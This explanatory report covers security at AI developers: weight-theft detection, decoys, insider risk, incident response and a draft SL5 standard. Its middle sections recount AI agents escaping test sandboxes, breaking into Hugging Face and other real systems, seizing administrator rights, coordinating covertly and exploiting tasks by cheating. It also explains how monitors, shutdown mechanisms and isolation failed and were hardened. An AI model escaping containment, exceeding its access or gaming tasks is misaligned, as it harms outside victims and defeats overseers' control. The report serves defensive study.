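Anthropic's 2024 plans included playbooks, which are prepared steps for investigating and responding to alerts, and a casebook in which analysts manage incidents. For the Sunday alert, software might open a case and attach the approval record, the account's recent logins and its outgoing traffic. An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. For example, a colleague may have approved the access on Saturday evening so that the engineer could repair a damaged copy. The analyst can phone that colleague to confirm and close the case within minutes.

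The analyst should not ask the engineer through the company's chat system, because an intruder who controls her account could answer. If the engineer herself is the suspect, the analyst should secure the evidence before anyone speaks to her, and a small group with legal advice should take over.

If nobody can explain the access, the team ends the session, cancels the permission and disconnects the laptop. With model weights, it's too risky to watch an intruder for a while to learn what else they control, as investigators sometimes prefer to do, because the company can't recall a copied file. If the team blocks an account by mistake, the company can restore it the next morning.

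The time a security team has to contain an intruder depends on the bandwidth limit. If containment takes six hours, an intruder limited to ten megabits per second could copy 27 gigabytes, less than 3 per cent of a one-terabyte model. At one gigabit per second, the intruder could copy the whole model more than twice.

Before closing the case, the team finds out how the intruder got in, checks for other accounts they used, and replaces any keys they could have seen. If the alert was false, the team adjusts the test that produced it. To trace an intrusion, investigators need logs that go back to when it began. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and doesn't discover an April intrusion until October, investigators can't see how the intruder got in.

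Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from customer traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, ai.rud.is reports. It argues that some attacks look harmless until someone compares many requests, and says it found several attacks on customers through stolen accounts or keys only by making such comparisons.

### Decoys and fake weights

A decoy, or honeypot, is a file, account or server with no real use that triggers an alert when someone accesses it. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights. To be convincing, these would need a plausible name, size and location, and they could be random numbers or the weights of an old, weak model.

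An alert from decoy weights is rarely a false alarm because nobody needs to read them for honest work. The anomaly test, by contrast, has to distinguish a thief from engineers who read the real weights as part of their jobs. False alarms from decoys come mostly from automatic programs, such as backup tools, which the team can exclude, and from the occasional curious employee.

Anthropic describes decoys as a source of "high precision detection", which means that most of the alerts are real, but decoys can still miss many thieves. They work best against an outsider who has just got in and is searching for the weights. An engineer who uses the model every day knows where the real file is, and the people who maintain the decoys know which files to avoid. A lack of alerts therefore doesn't show that a company has no disloyal insiders.

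Fake weights can also waste a thief's time. If bandwidth is strictly limited, the thief may spend days copying a worthless file while the security team learns how the data is getting out.

### Insider-risk programmes

Logs record what an account does but seldom show why. Insider-risk programmes add information about the people involved through screening before they start work, training, monitoring, and ways for colleagues to raise concerns. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists regular training for employees and contractors alongside screening and monitoring. In 2024, Anthropic planned to teach employees about insider risk and set up a formal programme to encourage them to report it.

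Colleagues can notice things that never appear in a log, such as an undisclosed second job or unusual questions about another team's work. Employees can also report attempts to recruit or pressure them. Anthropic's May 2025 threat model includes attackers who coerce staff into helping them. A coerced employee is more likely to come forward if the company treats the report as a request for help rather than as grounds for firing.

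How well screening works depends on the company that does it. During the eleven-month gap, outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people who worked through the human feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's weapons threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. These contractors could only talk to the models, so failures in screening them were much less dangerous than failures in screening people who can request the weights.

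Anthropic's 2024 plans called for regular building sweeps with equipment that detects hidden surveillance devices, extra sweeps around particular events or threats, and tests in which people try to get past physical security.

Employees may also need to report the company itself, for example if a control it describes as complete doesn't work. Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting suspected breaches of its RSP and protecting the people who report them. The version it released internally in February 2026 added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. A security engineer can therefore raise an unconfirmed suspicion without making a formal accusation.

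Anthropic activated ASL-3 without covering sophisticated insiders, but promised to keep improving its defences against them. It still excluded them in its February 2026 Risk Report, saying that stopping them would take more security investment than it had made so far. According to ai.rud.is, the August report contains the same exclusion, along with Anthropic's view that no frontier developer meets that standard.

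### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic wants to extend close monitoring from its computer systems to the development of its models. Its Roadmap includes a goal to move towards an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. Anthropic would keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to check them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and models. The aims include preventing theft and sabotage and ensuring that nobody has manipulated a model's training.

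An insider may be able to sabotage a model without breaking any access rule. For example, someone whose job is to edit training data could add examples that teach a model to obey a hidden phrase. A security log might record only that an engineer changed the dataset. Fuller development records could also include what she changed, the reason she gave, who reviewed the change and which models were later trained on the data. An AI system that compares the new examples with their stated purpose might notice the mismatch, and it can read far more records than human reviewers can.

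Anthropic tried something similar on a smaller scale. It checked a representative sample of the data and rewards used in later training against its Constitution, the published document describing how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on a sample of training data also flagged nothing. Either the existing reviews are good, or both methods miss well-hidden tampering. Anthropic could learn more by secretly planting examples of tampering and counting how many the reviewers and the AI system catch.

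A record this complete would also be valuable to a thief, because it brings together knowledge that is meant to be kept in separate compartments. The AI system that analyses the record needs to read across those compartments too. Anthropic would have to protect both the record and the system at least as carefully as the most sensitive research they cover.

Anthropic will also decide for itself what counts as "critical" and how far it must move to meet the goal. As of 19 October 2026, ten weeks before the target date, the Roadmap's update log had no entry on this goal.

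The Roadmap doesn't discuss the privacy of the employees whose work the system would record. Anthropic's February Risk Report mentions a different privacy problem, in the automated checks on the company's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. The checks sampled the tool's actions for more than 90 per cent of employees, but a fairly small minority had opted out. Some of them used Claude Code with customers' data, which required privacy protections that the monitor could not yet provide. Exempting them protected customers' privacy but left some work with sensitive information unmonitored.

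Little public evidence shows how such monitoring affects trust among staff. Employees who know that an AI system reads records of their work may be less willing to ask awkward questions about the company, including whether it follows its own policy. That would weaken the reporting channels that insider-risk programmes depend on, so those channels may need to stay outside the central records.

### OpenAI's two response plans

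OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. The safety plan covers a broad range of incidents, including the "critical safety incidents" that California's frontier AI law requires developers to report. The cybersecurity plan may also cover some reportable events. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the process for safety incidents in five steps:

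1. **Detection.** OpenAI may learn of an event from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, or its own review of activity on and off its platform.
2. **Triage.** Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and inform the relevant teams.
3. **Investigation and containment.** Response teams look for the cause, extent and effects, and act to limit the harm where necessary.
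4. **Repair.** OpenAI addresses the underlying causes, and may hold a review to record lessons and unfinished work.
5. **Outside reporting.** OpenAI checks whether a law requires a report or whether other outside contact is advisable, for example under a voluntary commitment. If a report is due, staff collect the necessary facts and send them to the authorities within the legal deadline.

The document gives no comparable account of the cybersecurity plan and does not explain how the two plans would work together if someone stole a model. A theft starts as a cybersecurity incident and becomes a safety problem once the thief can run the model without its filters. Security staff may then want to keep the theft quiet while they trace the intruder, but safety staff may want to warn the government at once. The company needs to settle in advance who decides when to warn the government.

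Legal deadlines can also make reporting difficult. The facts for a report come from the investigation and repair, and investigators may need weeks to establish what an intruder copied. If the deadline falls sooner, OpenAI has to report before it knows the full extent of the theft.

### Known cases at AI developers

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023.

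The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that the material included designs for Google's AI chips and networking technology, and software that lets thousands of chips work together. Neither newspaper lists model weights among the material. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the uploads began, so Google took at most that long to notice. Coverage of the verdict doesn't explain how the company found out.

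A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed this theft. If each page takes 50 kilobytes, 2,000 pages come to 100 megabytes, which a one-megabit-per-second connection can send in about 13 minutes. Some of the clearest warning signs were outside Google's network. While still employed there, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Beijing-based company, founded another, and told investors that he could copy Google's technology. An insider-risk programme that checks outside employment would have had a better chance of catching him than a bandwidth limit.

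A case at OpenAI moved much faster. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that on 30 September a recording device turned up in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI said it used its own models to study the device and trace its origin, and concluded that one of its engineers had planted it a few days earlier. The company fired him and informed the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

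These remain allegations, and the criminal complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the detail about the ticket to a filing in the case. A court later ordered him to stay in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*).

OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are correct, the planned theft did not require any of these. Someone listening to executives discuss a new training method could learn valuable information without opening a file, so the logs that protect the weights would not show the theft. The room had no security camera when the device was planted. OpenAI also said it had evidence that the engineer intended to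 plant more devices, so finding this one within days was especially valuable.

The contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 did not get any weights either. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, and The Next Web reports that the route had been open for several weeks. The contractors could reach Claude Mythos Preview while it was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident 90 minutes after the tip, which is a good response time, but its monitoring had not caught the misuse during the preceding weeks.

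This appears to be the incident that Bloomberg reported that month. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. The group supported this account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

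Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The nearest precedents are the leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND cites. This is mildly reassuring, since stolen weights that circulated widely would probably attract attention. It is much weaker evidence against theft by intelligence services, which would keep a stolen model secret, and a developer whose logs did not record the theft would have nothing to confirm.

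## What must security teams do about the company's own AI models?

In their first scaling policies, the companies planned for outsiders or disloyal employees trying to steal a file. By 2026 they were running large numbers of AI agents inside their networks. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Because it writes and runs code as part of its normal work, it already has the foothold in the network that a human intruder must first gain.

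Along with weight theft, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now lists the risks that the company's own models will hack their way out of its systems and that outsiders will use AI models to attack those systems. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra similarly have to stop people from misusing the model. They also have to catch harmful actions that nobody asked for, during development as well as after release. The companies' policies already partly covered these risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if the company never plans to release it, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers dangerous use of models inside Anthropic.

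A firewall normally keeps attackers out of a company's network, but with the company's own AI agents, the security team has to keep a possible attacker in. The people it protects are often outsiders whose websites an agent might break into. Limiting the amount of outgoing data slows down a thief who has got into the network, but it does little to stop an agent, which can log in to somebody else's server with a few kilobytes. The security team therefore has to block the agent's outgoing traffic completely or inspect all of it.

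Insider-risk programmes don't work well for models either. The threat of arrest and rules about disclosing second jobs don't apply to a model, so the closest thing to screening is alignment training, which other teams carry out. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard left some attackers out of scope because they could build new attacks from unknown software flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models did this from inside the company.

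### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability, and was running the models in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for solutions to their test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

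According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the main break-in ended. Its staff linked the alert to the attack the next day, and the company publicly named its models on 21 July.

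OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the shared service, responders found that agents had taken it over with administrator rights. The responders shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

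The July responders closed the hole and removed the intruder, which usually works when the intruder is human. But this intrusion came from OpenAI's own test, which OpenAI then restarted. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough either, since agents had learned some of this behaviour in training and would have carried it into the next run. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

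The test itself made matters worse because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

After the discovery, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model and withdrew researchers' access to it. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that the stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

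### OpenAI's requirements of 18 August

In August, OpenAI set out stronger security requirements for frontier research that it had started to apply. The requirements assume that some part of the environment will fail.

Code written by a model now needs a more strongly isolated sandbox, as does software that could be compromised by processing an agent's output. OpenAI runs high-risk code in virtual machines, which simulate a computer and restrict the code's access to the real one.

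Network separation has to hold even if one component is compromised. In July, the sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a shared service that had one, so taking control of that service gave access to the internet. OpenAI now restricts traffic at the sandbox and, independently, in the surrounding cluster. It has also added controls to stop a compromised service from opening a new route for itself.

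OpenAI has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. Before the incident, many research jobs used the same credentials for the shared service, which made it easy for agents in separate runs to leave each other messages. OpenAI is building automated systems in which its own models continuously attack the new boundaries to test them. It is also adding tripwires, which work like the decoys that catch human intruders.

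A single good barrier is not enough because developers run these tests so many times. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping in each run, the chance of at least one escape over 20,000 runs is 86 per cent. Adding a second, independent barrier that fails just as rarely cuts this to 0.02 per cent. The real odds in July were worse than such a calculation would give, because the agents shared what they found and later ones could build on it.

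### From alert to pause

OpenAI also monitors the models directly. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more expensive AI reviewers. These reviewers examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, the August rules require such monitoring during all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools.

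OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June the staff on call let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to stop it unless they had a reason to let it continue.

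The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it covers (inference means running a model to produce outputs), though the share varies considerably between workloads. An overhead this large gives a company a lasting reason to monitor less.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several layers the system had by the end of October. The detectors that use the least compute may not recognise new kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5 per cent of the traffic they don't flag. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when the company replayed the July incident, the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face.

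That would have been ample time. But Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes* (2026) points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. During its investigation, the company had also used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

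### What Critical meant for Astra

Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident, got stricter rules than other models because of the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it began to introduce isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It also put all use of Astra as an agent under monitoring, whereas Sol had to be monitored only during training and evaluation. The measures for the weights are meant to prevent theft, while most of the others guard against actions by the model itself.

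OpenAI's paused work on Astra could resume once engineers had moved it to an environment that met the new controls, and safety and alignment research went first. Separately, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended the monitoring.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer because it wanted to use smaller runs first to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, and formally designated Astra as Critical four days later. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The designation changed little for work inside the company, since OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly Critical for more than three weeks. It mainly affected the release, for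 which OpenAI limited access to the strongest cyber functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by pointing to the model's behaviour. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the test reproduces a failure OpenAI already knew about and had been training its models to avoid.

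### The escape of 20 September

About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet and contact an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the flag, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the rule for the most severe alerts applied, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the breach.

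The upgrades since July had therefore improved detection more than the ability to stop a model. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, calls those upgrades insufficient. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and its incident report links the pause to this escape.

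After July, OpenAI kept a few connections from its restricted environments for metrics, logging and authentication. Before training resumed on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, and that these weaknesses gave them some form of internet access. Some of the routes out therefore ran through systems the company needed for oversight. OpenAI patched the flaws, told the vendors and adopted the simpler rule that frontier training takes place without any internet access until the company considers its safeguards adequate. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "building an offline world".

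Outside reviewers found further problems. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

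In November OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of receiving an order. The Chinese news site IT Home (2026) reports that Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on a shutdown mechanism in each research project. This addresses the weakness exposed in September, although someone must give the order before the 35 seconds begin.

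The offline rule also applies only during research. Once a model is in internal use, employees can give it access to much of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. The review before internal use has to be reliable because OpenAI lifts the strictest isolation just as the model gains this access.

### Anthropic's incidents and changes

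On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models did not have to break out, because an outside testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although they had been told it was not. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In early August OpenAI reported that its models had gone beyond their limits at two outside testing partners, and Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models after a testing company's configuration error, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Even a developer's security team that does its own job well may depend on a sandbox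 that it has never inspected.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better detector.

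The main new control is a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This can be much faster than OpenAI's rule, under which an agent may continue while staff investigate, but a false alarm ends a legitimate run. The classifier also has to work differently in training, because a model that loses rewards whenever it sets off the alarm might learn to avoid the alarm and keep the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the training version for this reason.

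Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should check this before each evaluation. They should first let the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that every task has a solution, which would have removed much of what drove the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July. Testers should tell the model in the prompt not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access, and a monitor should be able to end the run.

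Anthropic did much of its hardening before the incidents. In early April it moved staff from other work to security because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Both changes help against thieves as well as models. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

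Anthropic also traces part of the problem to training tasks that models can complete only, or more easily, by cheating. In an experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating had been rewarded or could be. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack infrastructure belonging to Anthropic and others. Before this training, it did not misbehave as much. During a month-long freeze on changes in April, Anthropic had flagged more than 10 per cent of its production training environments for problems, including opportunities to cheat and tasks that did not work. Security teams therefore depend on researchers to build these tasks carefully.

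### Did the thresholds or the incidents trigger these measures?

| Pause | Main trigger | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet | Hugging Face incident | Individual review and new controls |
| OpenAI, summer: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face incident, with early signs about Astra | Hardened environments, wider monitoring |
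| OpenAI, 7 August: Astra work below the new security bar | Possible Critical capability | Move to an environment that meets the bar |
| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of the most capable models | Escape of 20 September | Red teaming, repairs and no internet access |
| Anthropic, summer: cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Incidents at outside testers | New classifiers, stronger isolation and rules for partners |

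Only the pause of 7 August clearly followed from a capability threshold, though OpenAI says the thresholds played a larger role. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The case of Astra partly supports this account. The decision to tighten controls on the model came from tests and expert assessments, before it had caused any known harm, and the framework would have required a response even if there had been no incidents that summer.

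Judging by their dates and content, the measures seem to have been prompted mostly by the incidents. OpenAI stopped research runs in July, more than two weeks before the warning about Astra. Its August monitoring rule starts with models like Sol, which it had rated only High. The framework had no worked-out standard for Critical, and in its technical report OpenAI presents most of the new architecture as lessons from Hugging Face. The September pause came after OpenAI had applied its Critical-level requirements and restarted training under them.

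The High threshold did not prevent the July incident. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February. At that level, the framework forbids deployment until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks, but OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the break-in. OpenAI's behavioural monitors also did not run on the evaluations from which the agents escaped.

It is also unclear why the July research model did not count as Critical. OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated as Critical, and that designation came seven weeks after the July break-in. A model can meet the threshold by planning and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In July the agents found unknown flaws and combined them to break into Hugging Face's production systems, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI could answer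 that the agents worked as a group with enormous computing power, that they used credentials other people had left exposed, and that Hugging Face may not have been a hardened target in the framework's sense.

A threshold based on a model's capabilities may therefore be slow to trigger a response to what models have already done. OpenAI is adding triggers to its incident response plan for actual behaviour, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. The triggers will specify the response for each level of severity.

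## What would protection against the best-resourced states take?

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Better technology may eventually make SL5 possible, but companies could still need government help because they cannot buy some of the defences that states use against each other.

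### What states can do that other attackers can't

The strongest state attackers are permanent organisations with large budgets. RAND cites reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that North Korea spends roughly $400 million to $800 million on such work. Even the most advanced states seldom run top-priority operations, but when they do, they can use four abilities that are especially hard for a company to counter.

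States can stockpile software flaws that defenders don't know about. RAND treats this as a separate technique from finding a single flaw, because an attacker with a stockpile can replace each flaw that the defenders repair and use a different one for each layer of defence. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, some experts think that today's commercial products cannot defend any internet-connected system against a state. Disconnecting the system helps, but RAND lists ways into isolated networks too. Its examples of breached organisations include US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, both of which had invested heavily in security.

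States can also tamper with hardware before it reaches the company. If an attacker alters a chip during manufacture, the chip may not enforce the protections that the company's software relies on, and the company would find the alteration very hard to detect.

A state can pressure employees in ways a criminal gang usually can't, for example by threatening relatives who live under its control. It can also train someone for years to apply for a suitable job. A company has to detect this without intelligence files or most government records.

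Finally, states can get physically close to the machines. They can tap cables, break in, or read the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Few companies have experience defending against that last technique.

RAND's experts disagreed especially about stray signals and large stockpiles of software flaws. The judgement that SL5 was impossible therefore depends partly on techniques on which even specialists have little shared evidence.

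### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a first draft of what a developer would need. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 whose technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though they do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

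The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is far too short to construct a shielded building or design a new chip, so version 0.1 of the standard covers only the work on facilities, hardware and staff that has to start years ahead.

The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use. Each entry repeats the catalogue's text and adds what SL5 requires. The additions to ten of the controls mostly refer readers to existing NIST guidance on supply chains, while others call for products that nobody sells yet. A company that met all 43 would still fall short of SL5, because the full standard will also include most of the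 controls from existing high-security baselines.

The controls apply to a set of nested areas. Everything that touches protected information belongs to the SL5 Network, which has no connection to outside networks. Its equipment is in specially built rooms called Red Zones, and encrypted lines can link several sites. Within the network, the models that need SL5 protection run in Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only software the company has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave. Researchers, and models doing research, run their experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

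| What a state can use | Main protections in the draft | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many unknown software flaws | No outside connections; very little software near the weights | Whether encrypted lines between sites can withstand a state |
| Altered chips and equipment | Tamper protection from design onwards; inspection before use | Whether suitable AI chips will be available in time |
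| Coerced or planted staff | Five levels of vetting; two people for critical operations | Whether a private company can vet people well enough |
| Physical access and stray signals | Shielded rooms without windows, double-door entrances, no wireless devices | Whether a company can credibly certify its own rooms |

The rooms follow an applicable part of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for places where people handle their most sensitive information. The draft also calls for shielding around the racks that process protected models, to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. One reason for the shielding is that Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might be able to communicate secretly by modulating its hardware's emissions.

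### Three of the controls

To prevent theft over the network, control SC-7(10) requires a limit on how fast data can leave, like the one in Anthropic's ASL-3 protections but built into hardware. The company sets the limit low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

The draft gives no figure, but a simple calculation shows how strict such a limit could be. For the theft of a one-terabyte model to take ten years, total traffic leaving the enclave must stay below about 25,000 bits per second, or roughly 800 tokens per second at four bytes per token. A single server producing 5,000 tokens per second would generate about six times that much traffic. If the thief compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, the theft takes two and a half years.

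A company with millions of customers couldn't serve them from such an enclave. The draft is aimed mainly at a developer close to automating AI research, which may gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. Such a developer would still have to use the enclave's outgoing capacity carefully. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, removing the model's reasoning from its answers, and sending out only high-level experiment plans for less capable models to carry out.

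Anything larger than the limit allows has to travel on encrypted physical media. This is a serious problem for training a model across several sites, which normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. One speculative idea in the draft is to carry the updates between sites once a day. The control also depends on the weights being much larger than the output the company needs to send. If models shrink or the output grows, the company will need another defence.

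Under PE-2(3), only people with SenL-5, the highest of the five sensitivity levels, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, so a technician acting under threat would have to deceive a colleague. Everyone else, including suppliers and employees at the level below, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do.

How much this achieves depends on the vetting behind it. Candidates fill in a form modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and for the top two levels the company interviews them and their references. It rescreens SenL-5 holders every 13 months. But a private company can check candidates' answers only against sources it may lawfully use, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors staff.

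The rule may also be hard to apply to researchers. Every workplace with access to the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone, even a remote office. A company would have to vet most of its researchers to the highest level, which the draft reserves for the custodians of the weights, or have those custodians spend their days escorting researchers. It could avoid this by dividing Red Zones into more and less sensitive areas with different rules, but this version of the draft doesn't provide for that.

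SC-49 separates the AI chip (the accelerator) from the host, the ordinary computer that controls it. In many systems, whoever controls the host can read the accelerator's memory, including the weights. Under the standard, the accelerator decides what the host may read, and even an administrator can't overrule it. Together with the encryption rules, this would work as follows:

1. The weights reach the host in encrypted form, and the host does not have the key.
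2. The accelerator blocks the host's access to part of its memory.
3. It decrypts the weights there and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts whatever the host needs to handle, and only then restores access.

An intruder who used an unknown flaw to take over the host would find only encrypted data. The same separation would help against a cloud company that owns the host, which is the attacker Habryka and Anthropic's staff disagreed about. Because the owner could also attack the chip, the draft adds tamper protection that may erase sensitive data when it detects an attempt.

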